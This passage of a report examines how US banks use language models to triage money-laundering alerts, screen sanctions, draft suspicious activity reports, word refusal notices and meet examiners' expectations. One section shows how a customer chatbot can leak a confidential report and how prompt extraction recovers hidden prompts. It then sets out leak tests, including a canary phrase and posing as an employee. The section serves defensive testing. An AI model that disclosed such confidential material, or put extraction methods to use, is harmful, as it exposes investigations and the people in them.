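| The same, with counterfactual checks | 75 | 67 |

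The language model alone found fewer suspicious alerts than any other method, and escalated more innocent ones than either statistical model. It did much better once the system also retrieved the bank's policies, the customer's profile and similar past cases. The counterfactual checks then changed or removed a key fact to see whether the recommendation and the stated reasons changed accordingly. The full system escalated 81% fewer innocent alerts than the simple rules and only three fewer suspicious ones. But it still failed to escalate a quarter of the suspicious alerts, which it either closed or put on a watch list. Torres and colleagues don't name the language models they used, and synthetic alerts may be easier or harder than real ones, so the ranking of the methods is probably more informative than the exact figures.

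Wrong closures are easier to count in sanctions screening, where a tester can know for certain who is on the list. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, created 12,200 synthetic customers, 1,200 of whom were people on the UK or EU list, often with slightly altered names or birth dates. Three open models then reviewed the resulting alerts under a written policy that let them close an alert only on clear evidence that the customer was someone else. A small discrepancy in the birth date didn't count as clear evidence.

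A simple rule that closed alerts only when the dates conflicted sent 24.4 innocent customers per 1,000 to a second reviewer. The three models sent between 0.6 and 16.9, but they wrongly closed alerts on 1.5% to 2.2% of the listed people who had triggered one. All three still passed the test Huyut had set in advance, which required a miss rate no more than two percentage points worse than the rule's, allowing for statistical uncertainty.

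Huyut then found that a coding error in the test data had given 21 of the listed people birth dates that conflicted with the list, so the rule had followed the policy in closing their alerts. Without those 21, the rule missed nobody and all three models failed. A bank with a similar error in its test cases could easily approve an unsafe model.

The models failed for different reasons. One treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, another treated reordered or mistyped names as different names, and the third closed alerts that, according to its own explanation, should have been escalated. Ordinary software can catch the third mistake by comparing the model's decision with its stated findings. Huyut concludes that a bank should use such models only after a fixed rule has checked the dates, and should escalate every alert where the name is in doubt.

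To find alerts that were wrongly closed in live use, the bank can have experienced investigators recheck a random sample of closed alerts. The investigators shouldn't know what the model decided, so the bank should mix in escalated alerts and some known suspicious cases. They should also work from the original records, because a summary that left out the suspicious payment would mislead them too.

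Suppose the model closes 10,000 alerts in a quarter, and reviewers find that three of a random 600 should have gone to an investigator. The bank would estimate about 50 wrong closures, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10 to 145. Random samples are more useful here than in sanctions screening, because suspicious transactions are much more common than sanctioned customers. The bank can narrow the range by sampling more alerts of the riskiest types. It should also review some customers who never triggered an alert, since reviewing alerts can't reveal activity that the monitoring software missed.

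### Gathering evidence

An investigator looking into the nine payments would want to know where the money came from and where it went after the exchange. A language model can run these searches as an agent, choosing each query based on the last result. Fu, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AMLBench* on 24 real cryptocurrency security incidents from 2018 to 2025. The agent started with a few known transfers and searched the surrounding records for others connected with the case. The records contained 5.05 million transfers in all.

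When the agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, an average of 81% of the transfers it submitted belonged to the case, according to the researchers' labels. Its searches brought up 85% of the relevant transfers, including any it left out of its answer. An investigator who accepted that answer would include some unrelated people's payments and miss some relevant transfers. On the largest case, the theft from the crypto exchange Bybit, models differed substantially in how many relevant transfers they kept after finding them. A bank can check whether an agent drops relevant transfers by logging every record it retrieves and comparing the log with its final report.

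These cases began with a known crime, so they don't show whether an agent can tell a suspicious customer from an innocent one. A bank also usually sees only its own side of a payment, whereas a public blockchain shows both.

A model can also explain to the investigator why the software raised an alert. The Singapore bank OCBC uses one this way when looking for money mules, people whose accounts move the proceeds of fraud. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that analysts confirmed 89% of the new system's alerts in its first month of live use, compared with 61% under the old rules. Monthly alerts rose from 211 to 302, which implies that confirmed alerts roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269.

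This is one of the few published results from a live system, but a conventional statistical model chose the customers. The language model only turned the ten factors that most influenced each score into a short explanation. Analysts said the explanations made alerts easier to assess, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how much time the explanations saved. Analysts received the explanation with the alert, so persuasive wording might have led them to confirm some cases they would otherwise have cleared. The 89% doesn't measure how many mules the system missed. On earlier data, it missed about one in five known mules.

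Blinded evaluators rated explanations from three open models on 20 alerts. The model that OCBC chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy but 2.9 for completeness. The three models' most common errors included overstating how much a factor had contributed, occasionally tenfold, and misinterpreting the ratio of money in to money out. All 20 alerts concerned confirmed money mules, so the test couldn't show whether a model would write an equally convincing case against an innocent customer. A bank could test that by including alerts that investigators had cleared.

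### Drafting the narrative

Six investigators at a financial technology company rated suspicious activity reports (SARs) drafted by Co-Investigator AI, giving an average score of 3.06 out of 5 for efficiency. Naik and colleagues converted that score into a time saving of about 61%, the best-known figure on SAR drafting, but nobody measured the time. On the same conversion, the lowest possible score of 1 would become a saving of 20%. The drafts' reported 70% completeness is also an average rating, 3.52 out of 5. The ratings suggest that investigators found the drafts moderately useful, but there was no comparison with people writing reports unaided.

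Naik and colleagues first gave case data directly to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were coherent in simple cases. In complicated ones, the models invented interactions and transactions even when told not to add anything, and correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved. They therefore divided the work among several agents, which identify the type of crime, examine the transactions, write the draft and check it against the data. An investigator edits the result. The models they started with are now old, but even a newer model that invents less needs checking, because one false statement in a SAR can lead the police to investigate the wrong person.

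The most reliable check is to trace every sentence to a record. Suppose a model produces a draft about the nine payments:

| Sentence in the draft | What the records contain | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Nine people sent the customer $8,100 between 3 and 6 March. | Nine matching payments | Keep |
| None of them had paid him before. | A search of the last 90 days only | Search the full history |
| He could not explain the payments. | A call note: he said they were for a group holiday | Correct |
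| He opened the account to move stolen money. | Nothing | Delete |

Software can check the amounts and dates in the first sentence, but a person has to check the third, because the call took place and only the account of what was said is wrong. Torres and colleagues measured similar problems in triage explanations. When the model worked without retrieved evidence, 38% of its citations pointed to items that weren't in the evidence. The full system reduced this to 2%, partly because it automatically rejected invented citations. Even then, for 12% of sentences, the cited evidence didn't contain the relevant names or figures, so someone still has to open the record and check it.

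Tracing sentences back to the records also can't reveal what the draft leaves out. If the draft never mentioned the call, every sentence could be accurate and the police would still not know that the customer had offered an explanation. The reviewer therefore also has to start with the important records and look for each one in the draft.

*SCAFDS* (2026), a proposed system for detecting fraud between banks, applies a stricter version of sentence tracing. It suppresses any statement about a suspicious transaction unless the transaction contributed enough to the detection model's score. This stops the language model from adding its own accusations, but the contribution only shows why the software flagged the payment, not that the payment was suspicious. The call note would probably have no score. *A Regulatory Governance Framework for AI-Driven Financial Fraud Detection in U.S. Banking* notes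 that FinCEN hasn't explained how banks should use such outputs in a narrative. It is safer to describe what the customer did and keep the model's scores in the supporting file.

Boilerplate is harder to catch because it can be accurate. A model might write that the customer "engaged in rapid movement of funds inconsistent with his profile and with no apparent lawful purpose". That sentence would fit thousands of accounts, and an officer would learn nothing from it about the nine senders or the exchange. Co-Investigator AI stores earlier narratives to keep new ones consistent, which could make the problem worse. One test is to remove the names, dates and amounts from the draft and from other recent ones, then compare them. If they are nearly identical, the draft probably doesn't explain what is unusual about this case. Another test is to give the narrative to an investigator who hasn't seen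 the file and ask them what happened and why it matters.

### FinCEN's proposed reform

Banks meet their anti-money-laundering duties through programmes of policies, controls, testing and training. FinCEN (2026) proposed reforms to these programmes in *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs*, published in the Federal Register on 10 April, and withdrew an earlier proposal from 2024.

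Under the proposal, a bank's programme would count as effective if the bank both established and maintained it. To establish a programme, the bank would need independent testing, staff training, a responsible officer in the United States, and policies and controls based on a documented assessment of its risks. To maintain it, the bank would have to carry it out "in all material respects". FinCEN accepts that no bank can detect every illicit transaction, and wants banks to spend more effort on riskier customers and less on others.

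The distinction matters most for penalties. If a bank had properly established its programme, FinCEN could take enforcement action under the programme rule only for a "significant or systemic failure" to carry it out. The same limit would apply to significant supervisory action by bank regulators using powers delegated by FinCEN. The regulators would also have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice, except in urgent cases, and consider its views. These limits would not protect a bank that designed its programme badly or failed to update it as its risks changed. The proposal would not change criminal liability.

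FinCEN encourages banks to consider generative AI and other new technology but doesn't require it. Banks that experiment with it responsibly would face no extra risk of enforcement "solely" for doing so. When deciding whether to act against a bank, FinCEN's director would also consider whether the bank had demonstrable results from innovation, including "effective use of artificial intelligence". A bank could therefore get some credit if its model finds more crime, but not just for buying one.

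The OCC, the FDIC and the National Credit Union Administration jointly proposed matching rules. The Federal Reserve issued its own proposal on 7 July. BDO says it differs from the joint proposal by omitting the duty to notify and consult FinCEN 30 days before significant supervisory action and the authorisation to share confidential supervisory information. The Federal Reserve might therefore use its own banking powers to act against a state-chartered bank it supervises without FinCEN first reviewing the action.

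Neither proposal was final in August 2026, and FinCEN had given no target date. The deadline for comments was 9 June for FinCEN's proposal and 8 September for the Federal Reserve's. FinCEN plans for a final rule to take effect 12 months after it is issued, so even a rule issued in December 2026 wouldn't apply until December 2027. The existing programme rules apply until a final rule takes effect.

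### Would the reform make models safer to use?

The proposal is encouraging for a bank that has avoided using language models because one wrongly closed alert might lead to a penalty. It would direct examiners away from isolated mistakes, and it counts useful AI in the bank's favour. A bank could also justify letting a model close low-risk alerts if that freed investigators for harder cases.

The consultancy K2 Integrity (2026) is more cautious. It calls the proposal a small but meaningful step, and notes that many of the most important expectations, including those on innovation, appear in the introduction rather than the rule itself. For example, the assurance about experimenting with technology is in the introduction, while the proposed rule text covers the director's consideration of AI. Examiners may give the introduction less weight. K2 Integrity also wants regulators to define effectiveness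 more clearly. FinCEN evidently sees the difficulty, since it asked commenters whether its description of an effective programme was clear enough and whether banks needed more help to recognise a "significant or systemic failure".

The word "solely" also limits the assurance. An examiner who finds 50 wrongly closed alerts will object to the closures even if a model made them. The proposed limit on enforcement covers actions based on the programme rule, but the duty to file SARs is a separate rule. A bank with a sound programme could therefore still be liable for failing to file a required report, though FinCEN might treat an isolated failure leniently.

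A bank is more likely to have a systemic failure when a language model reviews its alerts than when a team of people does, even if the model makes fewer mistakes overall. A tired reviewer who overlooks a suspicious payment makes one isolated mistake, but a model that misclassifies a type of payment may close every similar alert for months, and each closure will look minor on its own.

The proposal would make it safer for a bank to try a language model, but the bank would still have to show that the model is good enough. No US rule sets an acceptable rate of wrong closures, and the regulators have rescinded their 2021 statement on how model-risk guidance applies to money-laundering systems. The most useful evidence is probably a comparison of the model with the bank's own staff on the same alerts, followed by regular blind reviews and a record of what the bank changed as a result. FinCEN gives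 the example of a bank that keeps treating a new type of customer as low-risk after its testing shows that those customers are high-risk. That bank's programme would not count as reasonably designed. By the same reasoning, a bank that keeps running a model after finding that it wrongly closes fraud alerts would be in a weak position, however good its written procedures are.

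## Refusing a customer after an identity or money-laundering check

A lender must give a refused applicant specific reasons, but federal law forbids it to tell anyone involved in a suspicious transaction that it has reported the transaction. These duties conflict less often than bankers tend to fear, because the applicant is entitled to the facts behind the decision and the secrecy covers only the suspicious activity report (SAR). A language model with access to both the facts and the SAR may easily confuse what it can disclose with what it must keep secret.

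### What the secrecy covers

A federal statute, 31 U.S.C. 5318(g)(2), bars banks from telling customers that they have filed a suspicious activity report (SAR) about them. The regulation for banks, eCFR's *§ 1020.320 Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, also bars them from disclosing any information that would reveal that a SAR exists. Banks have usually responded by telling customers very little, according to Subject to Inquiry's *Talk to Your Customers* (2026).

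In September 2026 FinCEN, the Federal Reserve, the FDIC, the OCC and the National Credit Union Administration issued a *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers*. It confirms that a bank may discuss the dates, amounts and parties of suspicious payments, ask where money came from, and tell a customer that it is closing an account over suspected fraud. If the customer works out from those facts that a suspicious activity report probably exists, the bank hasn't disclosed it. The agencies still advise banks to consider these conversations case by case.

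Banks also need to avoid telling customers that no suspicious activity report (SAR) has been filed on them. When FinCEN issued its 2010 confidentiality rule, it explained that if banks could freely confirm the absence of a SAR, declining to answer would imply that one existed. If a chatbot tells most customers "no, we haven't reported you" but tells a few "I can't discuss that", those few can infer that the bank has reported them.

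### Which refusal needs which notice

| Decision | Notice under federal law |
|---|---|
| Credit refused because the bank couldn't verify identity | ECOA notice with reasons; FCRA notice if a consumer report contributed |
| Credit refused because sanctions law forbids it | No ECOA notice |
| Credit refused because of suspicious payments | ECOA notice giving the facts, with no mention of a SAR |
| Card purchase declined at the till on signs of fraud | No ECOA notice |
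| Deposit account refused because of a consumer report | FCRA notice, which need not explain the refusal |
| Deposit account closed on suspicion | No general duty to explain; FCRA notice if a consumer report contributed |

The first row is open to dispute. Under the CFPB's Regulation B, a refusal isn't adverse action if "applicable law prohibits the creditor from extending the credit requested". A bank might argue that this covers a failed identity check, since it must have procedures for when not to open an account. But the bank writes those procedures itself, and the commentary doesn't address the argument. Sending the adverse-action notice is much safer and costs little.

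The CFPB's checklist of reasons has no entry for identity. A model choosing from it might pick "unable to verify residence", which would be false if the problem was the applicant's date of birth. The bank should write in its own reason and name the detail it couldn't verify. Before refusing, it must also use reasonable diligence to complete the application. Under the CFPB's commentary, this includes contacting the applicant promptly about missing information. If the bank sends a proper notice of incompleteness and the applicant doesn't reply by the deadline, it doesn't have to send another notice, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*.

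The sanctions exclusion applies only if the law forbids the loan. If the screening model mistakes an applicant for a listed person with a similar name, the law doesn't forbid lending to her, and a bank that relies on the exclusion to refuse her fails to give the notice it owes. The bank should therefore confirm the match before relying on the exclusion.

For a deposit account, the consumer report often comes from a specialist agency such as ChexSystems, which collects records of overdrawn and misused accounts. The FCRA notice doesn't have to include the reason for the refusal, so the customer may have to read the report to find it.

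Closing a deposit account often ends some credit too. If the customer has an overdraft line or a credit card with the bank, ending it is normally an adverse action that requires its own notice, unless the customer is currently behind on payments. A model that drafts a single closure letter for all the customer's accounts could leave out that notice.

### One refusal worked through

The customer who received nine payments of $900 and sent most of the money to a crypto exchange applies to the same bank later in March for a $12,000 personal loan. The loan officer sees the deposits on his statements and asks about them. He says they were for a group holiday, but sends no booking records by the deadline. She refuses the loan because she can't tell where the money came from. The bank's investigators have separately filed a SAR, which she hasn't seen.

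A language model might suggest any of these reasons:

| Draft reason | Assessment |
|---|---|
| We have reported your account to the authorities. | Reveals the SAR |
| You do not meet our internal standards. | Too vague for Regulation B |
| Excessive obligations in relation to income. | False |
| We could not verify the source of your recent deposits. | True, and silent on the SAR |

The last one can be more specific without becoming riskier:

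> We cannot approve your request for a $12,000 personal loan. The principal reason is that we could not verify the source of nine deposits totalling $8,100 that you received between 3 and 6 March. We asked for records of the group holiday you described and have not received them.

The standard ECOA paragraph and other required details would follow. If the loan officer would have refused him even with a genuine booking, she had another reason, and the notice must state it.

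If the bank then decides to close his current account, it could write:

> We will close your current account on 30 April because of activity that may be related to suspected fraud. Please move your salary and regular payments to another account before then.

The duties would conflict if the loan officer, or a model she used, had counted the SAR against the customer. The notice must give the principal factors actually considered, and one of them would be the SAR, which the bank can't mention. The statutory provision reproduced in Wolters Kluwer's *Liability shield* protects a bank from liability for failing to tell someone about a SAR, but it doesn't clearly excuse an incomplete credit notice. It is also unclear whether a bank may use SARs in credit decisions at all, since FinCEN's rule allows sharing within the bank only for purposes consistent with the Bank Secrecy Act. The simplest answer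 is to keep SARs away from underwriters and their models and have them assess the underlying transactions instead.

Banks don't have to send such a detailed closure letter. *Permission to Speak (and a Reason To)*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, points out that the joint statement creates neither a duty to explain nor a safe harbour for explanations. But a bank can no longer use SAR secrecy as an excuse for saying nothing. In *Banks should be required to explain the reason for an account closure*, Pratt (2026) calls on regulators to make explanations compulsory.

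### How an assistant leaks an investigation

Suppose a bank's chatbot can search the whole customer file, including the investigators' notes. A customer asks why his transfer is late, and the chatbot retrieves the most relevant passage and replies that the financial crime team filed a report on Tuesday. The chatbot disclosed the report by answering his question with the information it had, without anyone attacking the system.

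A drafted letter can reveal a suspicious activity report (SAR) in the same way, and so can an internal assistant's summary of the file if a branch employee reads it aloud to the customer. Free-text fields are a particular weakness because a bank may restrict access to its SAR database but still have "SAR filed, don't tell customer" in notes that every call-centre employee can open.

Telling the model never to mention suspicious activity reports helps, but the confidential information is still in its prompt. *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2024) showed that simple queries could often recover prompts meant to stay hidden. Newer models may resist such queries better, but a bank would be relying on that resistance in every conversation. A filter that blocks the words "suspicious activity report" would miss a paraphrase or a reply in Spanish.

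The sounder design is to give the customer-facing assistant its own login, with no permission to open SARs, investigation notes or any search index built from them. The assistant receives only a status such as "open", "restricted" or "closing", along with a message that trained staff have approved. The bank should also keep SARs out of the assistant's fine-tuning data, because a model can reproduce passages from its training text.

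Three tests can show whether the separation holds.

1. Log in with the assistant's own permissions and try to open the restricted records directly. Every attempt should fail, whatever the model would have done with the contents.
2. Create an invented customer with a fake SAR that contains a unique phrase, such as "copper heron 41". Question the assistant in several languages, pose as an employee, ask for summaries and letters, then search its replies, retrieved passages and logs for the phrase.
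3. Create pairs of invented customers whose accounts, transactions and restrictions are identical, except that one of each pair has a SAR. Hold the same conversations with both and ask a reviewer, or a trained classifier, to guess which is which.

The third test catches leaks that contain no forbidden words, such as a more guarded tone. With 1,000 conversations, half from each kind of customer, random guessing would be right about 500 times, and usually between 469 and 531 times. A score of 560 would mean that information is leaking. The bank should repeat all three tests when it connects a new data source, which is more likely to break the separation than a new model is.

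### Who the checks fail more often

An identity check can be accurate overall and still fail much more often for some groups. The best evidence comes from face recognition. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), of the US standards agency NIST, tested 189 algorithms for *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3*. When comparing two photographs, many were 10 to 100 times more likely to accept the wrong person if the faces were Asian or African American than if they were white. This error lets impostors through, so it harms people whose identities are stolen rather than applicants the bank turns away.

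Wrongful rejections matter more to an honest applicant than wrongful acceptances. In *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification technologies across demographics*, Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024) had 3,991 people try five commercial products that compare a selfie with an identity document. Two products showed no significant differences between groups, though one of them still rejected about a tenth of genuine users. A third product rejected Black participants and people with darker skin more often. These were specialised tools, so the results don't show how a general-purpose language model would do with the same photographs, and a bank shouldn't assume it would do better.

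Much of the problem with name matching is that many people share names. About one in five South Koreans has the surname Kim, so one Kim on a sanctions list produces far more false alerts than one person with a rare surname. In 2011 a car dealership refused to sell to Sergio Ramirez because TransUnion, a credit bureau, had compared only his first and last names with OFAC's sanctions list and flagged a possible match. His lawsuit covered 8,185 people with similar alerts. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose alerts had gone to potential creditors could recover damages.

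There is less published evidence on how models read documents. A model that checks for inconsistencies will find more of them for a customer who has two surnames, or whose passport and driving licence show different transliterations of her name, even if every document is genuine.

### Discrimination law when no credit is involved

ECOA covers the identity check if the applicant wants a loan. The official commentary on Regulation B lets a creditor consider immigration status but not refuse someone for coming from a particular country, unless a law restricts dealings with that country's citizens. ECOA doesn't cover someone who wants only a savings account, so that person has to rely on other laws for protection against discrimination.

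The main federal law against discriminatory refusals is 42 U.S.C. 1981, which dates from 1866 and gives everyone the same right as white citizens to make contracts, including those for deposit accounts. The Supreme Court has read the statute to cover ancestry and ethnic characteristics, so an Arab customer could sue a bank that singled him out for his name. It doesn't cover sex or religion as such, and appeals courts disagree about whether it stops private firms from treating non-citizens differently. The customer must prove that the bank discriminated intentionally and would have acted differently but for race. A bank therefore doesn't violate the statute simply by using software that makes more mistakes with some groups' names.

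The law professor Adam Levitin wrote on his blog that a bank can lawfully close accounts unless it does so because of race, Banking Dive reported. That is nearly right for deposit accounts under federal law, but the Americans with Disabilities Act also covers banks, so a blind customer who can't line up a selfie may be entitled to another way to prove her identity. Some states ban more kinds of discrimination. California's civil-rights law for businesses, for example, covers religion, national origin, citizenship and immigration status.

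In 2022, the CFPB tried to treat discrimination as an "unfair" practice even outside credit. A federal judge in Texas blocked this in 2023, and the agency later dropped its appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Opens ‘Debanking’ Probe Even as Employees Remain Sidelined*.

### Measuring the difference

A bank that counts only refusals will miss most of the harm. In an invented example, a bank compares 10,000 online applicants from each of two groups, nearly all of them genuine.

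| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| False name alerts | 100 | 500 |
| Failed face checks | 300 | 600 |
| Asked for more documents | 380 | 1,020 |
| Gave up | 40 | 210 |
| Refused | 5 | 15 |

Only ten more people in group B were refused, but 170 more gave up. The bank should also record how long each person waited.

The usual method of estimating race from surname and address works fairly well for name alerts, because the name causes the error, but badly for face checks, because people with the same surname can look very different. To test face checks, the bank needs volunteers whose identity it knows and who state their own race or skin tone. It can test name matching with pairs of applications that differ only in the name or its transliteration. If the gap between groups comes from matching on names alone, also comparing dates of birth may reduce it without letting more listed people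 through.

### The fair-banking order and models that recommend closures

In August 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14331, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, which targets "debanking". The CFPB's *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans and Fighting Debanking* defines debanking as restricting someone's access to financial services because of their political or religious beliefs. The order also covers restrictions based on lawful business activities, and it requires regulators to refer religious discrimination in credit to the Attorney General.

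The OCC and the FDIC issued a joint rule in April 2026 that removed "reputation risk" from bank supervision. It took effect on 9 June, according to Spencer Fane's *The Debanking Minefield*. The agencies may no longer press a bank to close accounts because of a customer's views, or solely because the customer runs a lawful but politically disfavoured business that might harm the bank's reputation. The regulator of credit unions finalised a similar rule in June. The Federal Reserve proposed its own in February, but the law firm Troutman still described it as unfinished in the summer.

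These rules restrain regulators and don't directly forbid a bank to close anyone's account, but banks face pressure from other sources. The OCC may count debanking against a bank that wants to open branches or merge, according to Woods Rogers' *“Fair Banking” Executive Order Directs Federal Regulators to Address Debanking* (2025). The Small Business Administration told its lenders to identify customers they had wrongly turned away and offer them service again (Greenberg Traurig's *Federal and State Efforts Intensify Focus on Debanking*).

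In October 2026 the OCC reported that all nine of the largest national banks had had policies that may have led them to restrict customers because of their beliefs or lawful business. It had reviewed nearly 100,000 complaints and about 420,000 pages of bank documents, according to *OCC Report Finds All Nine Largest National Banks Had Debanking Policies* (2026). The affected industries included coal, firearms, tobacco and digital assets. Comptroller Jonathan Gould said banks needn't serve every customer but should judge each on "objective, risk-based criteria". Levitin had dismissed the OCC's preliminary findings, saying they showed extra scrutiny rather than refusals.

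A language model that recommends closures could bring reputation risk back without anyone asking for it. It may read news about protests outside a gun shop and treat the controversy as a sign of crime. Compare two recommendations:

- Close: firearms retailer with extensive negative coverage.
- Close: monthly cash deposits rose from $8,000 to $40,000 while card sales stayed flat, and the owner gave two conflicting explanations.

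Only the second gives the bank facts about this customer that an employee can check and the owner can answer. The business type may still matter, because a shop that handles a lot of cash can be easier to use for laundering. It isn't clear how far a bank can rely on industry-wide risks before regulators call its criteria too broad. The bank can at least test whether the model recommends closure as often when a furniture shop has the same transactions, or when a customer's donations go to a church instead of a mosque. It should also avoid a rule that closes every account on which it files a SAR, since a bank may file one without taking action on the account.

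Berry (2026), in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, reported that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost their accounts in recent months, and that experts linked this to the administration's immigration policies. The fair-banking order protects beliefs and lawful business, so it would do little for someone whose account a model flagged because of a foreign name and money sent abroad. That customer would probably have to rely on section 1981 or state law, and would need to learn enough about the closure to show intent to discriminate.

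The CFPB is now acting against the banks in the OCC's report and checking their adverse-action notices as part of its debanking work, according to Compliance Week's *CFPB targets debanking practices after OCC report* (2026). It has clear authority over loans and cards under ECOA, which covers religion but not political opinion. Its authority over deposit accounts is doubtful, and Law360's *CFPB's Debanking Push Puts Enforcement Reset To The Test* suggests that the campaign may exceed it. Gould also plans to consider further rules for the largest banks, so a bank that uses a model for closures should keep a record of the facts behind each closure that it could defend under a stricter standard.

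## Documenting, validating and monitoring the model for US examiners

Federal guidance covers how to validate a scorecard, but the bank agencies left language models out when they rewrote it in April 2026. A bank that uses a language model still has to show that its discrimination tests, refusal reasons and alert reviews worked, so it must decide largely for itself what to record and how much testing is enough.

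### The 2026 guidance on models

Model risk management is how a bank builds, validates, approves and monitors the models it relies on. From 2011, the main US guidance was known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC replaced it with new guidance, issued as SR 26-2 by the Federal Reserve and as Bulletin 2026-13 by the OCC. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also rescinded the agency's handbook on models, its 1997 guidance on credit scoring and the 2021 interagency statement on money-laundering models.

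The new guidance defines a model as a complex method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into numerical estimates, and describes good practice in developing, validating and governing such models. Validation means independently testing whether a model is fit for its intended use, which includes checking that its design suits the purpose and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. The guidance extends this to models a bank buys from a vendor. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism" on that ground alone.

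The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them "novel and rapidly evolving", so it may cover only part of a lending system. Suppose a language model reads income from payslips, a scorecard rates the applicant, and a fixed rule refuses everyone below 110 points. The guidance covers only the scorecard, since it also excludes simple fixed rules. The bank could validate the scorecard thoroughly and still refuse people because the language model recorded fortnightly pay as monthly pay. Testing the whole chain, from the uploaded document to the decision, makes more sense.

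The agencies also promised that "in the near future" they would issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI. It was still forthcoming in May 2026, according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026). Such a request only collects comments, so any guidance based on it would take longer.

The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* agrees that the old framework suited language models badly but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement. It also warns banks not to rely too heavily on the label "guidance", because GAO concluded that SR 11-7 was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. But that law, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress, defines "rule" broadly enough to include many policy statements, so GAO's conclusion didn't make SR 11-7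 binding on banks. The article argues more convincingly that examiners will still ask about language models, whatever the guidance covers.

### The OCC's framework for its examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a framework for examiners to use when asking those questions. "Super Intelligence", or SI, has been the US administration's official name for artificial intelligence since an executive order of September 2026, and the term implies no particular level of ability. The OCC says it prepared the framework with SI's help and that a human reviewed, edited and approved the text.

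The framework has 16 components in six pillars. The questions in the last column are invented examples for a bank whose model drafts credit memos.

| Pillar | What it covers | What an examiner might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system may do | Can it recommend a refusal, or only summarise the file? |
| Risk | The consequences of a wrong output or action | What happens to an applicant if the memo omits a payment? |
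| Control | Measures against unauthorised or unsafe actions | Which customer records can it open? |
| Oversight | Who monitors the system and who is accountable | Who sees the number of corrected memos each month? |
| Resilience | Detecting, containing and recovering from failures | Can underwriters work without it for a week? |
| Assurance | Evidence that the controls still work | When did anyone last test the version now in use? |

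The pillars come with an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. A bank may base a use's tier on the potential consequences, how much authority the system has and how closely people oversee it. These factors matter more than technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

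Lenders should be careful with the second half of that example. A credit memo is an internal draft, but if the underwriter reads nothing else, an omission from it can decide the application. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists other factors a bank may weigh, including the effect on customers and whether the bank can reverse the result. Whatever the bank calls it, a memo that contributes to refusals should score high for its effect on customers.

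The OCC's framework sets no expectations for banks and contains no enforceable standards. Banks don't have to use it to assess themselves (Newsroom America, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use*, 2026), and examiners should adapt their work to a community bank's size and risks. But Schroeder notes in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026) that banks typically comply closely with such documents. A bank that knows its examiner's questions would be wise to prepare answers.

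Examiners may now have less power to act on those answers. The top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has urged regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate criticism of banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*.

### Does the framework neglect borrowers?

Better Markets, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, criticised the framework on 23 November. Its main complaint was that the OCC doesn't address the risk of models rejecting creditworthy applicants without a clear reason, and so leaves banks to work out for themselves how AI affects fair lending. Evan LeFlore, the group's AI director, asked how a bank can "claim its processes are credible" if it can't explain a refusal (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026)).

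The framework does have a compliance component. According to Morrison Foerster's summary, it says that SI doesn't change a bank's legal obligations and may help the bank meet them. It also says that a system's complexity, opacity and speed can make it harder to explain an outcome or detect a violation, and suggests that banks consider compliance at every stage from design to retirement. An examiner could read this component as covering both discrimination testing and the reasons given for refusals.

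Better Markets still has a point, because the framework mentions compliance only in general terms and doesn't instruct examiners to ask for a paired test or approval rates by group. The omission matters more because the OCC and the CFPB have already stopped looking for disparate impact. An OCC examiner who followed the framework closely might never ask whether a model approves fewer Black applicants.

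In a report the week before, Better Markets had called for a guaranteed explanation of every adverse credit decision made with AI, and for independent audits of lending models. ECOA already gives refused applicants a right to specific reasons, so the first demand is mostly for better enforcement, but compulsory audits would be a new requirement.

Phillip Basil, the group's director of economic growth and financial stability, made two further criticisms. He said the framework omits the principle that a bank's board and senior managers are ultimately responsible for its risks. That is only partly fair, because the framework suggests that they identify accountable executives and receive information on important uses, though it uses "may" rather than "must". Basil also called the framework inconsistent on whether AI is a separate category of risk. The OCC tells examiners not to treat it as one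 and doesn't require banks to set a separate risk appetite for AI (how much of a risk the bank will accept), yet the governance component suggests that the board may set one. A bank can reconcile the two by treating a separate risk appetite as optional, but the OCC could have been clearer.

### State examiners, the Treasury and mortgage buyers

The OCC's framework applies only to the banks it supervises. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks by number, and in September 2026 their umbrella group, CSBS, published an examination playbook. The playbook gives examiners questions to ask, documents to request and risk tiers (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). For many small banks it will be more relevant than either federal text, because the OCC doesn't supervise them and their assets are far below $30 billion.

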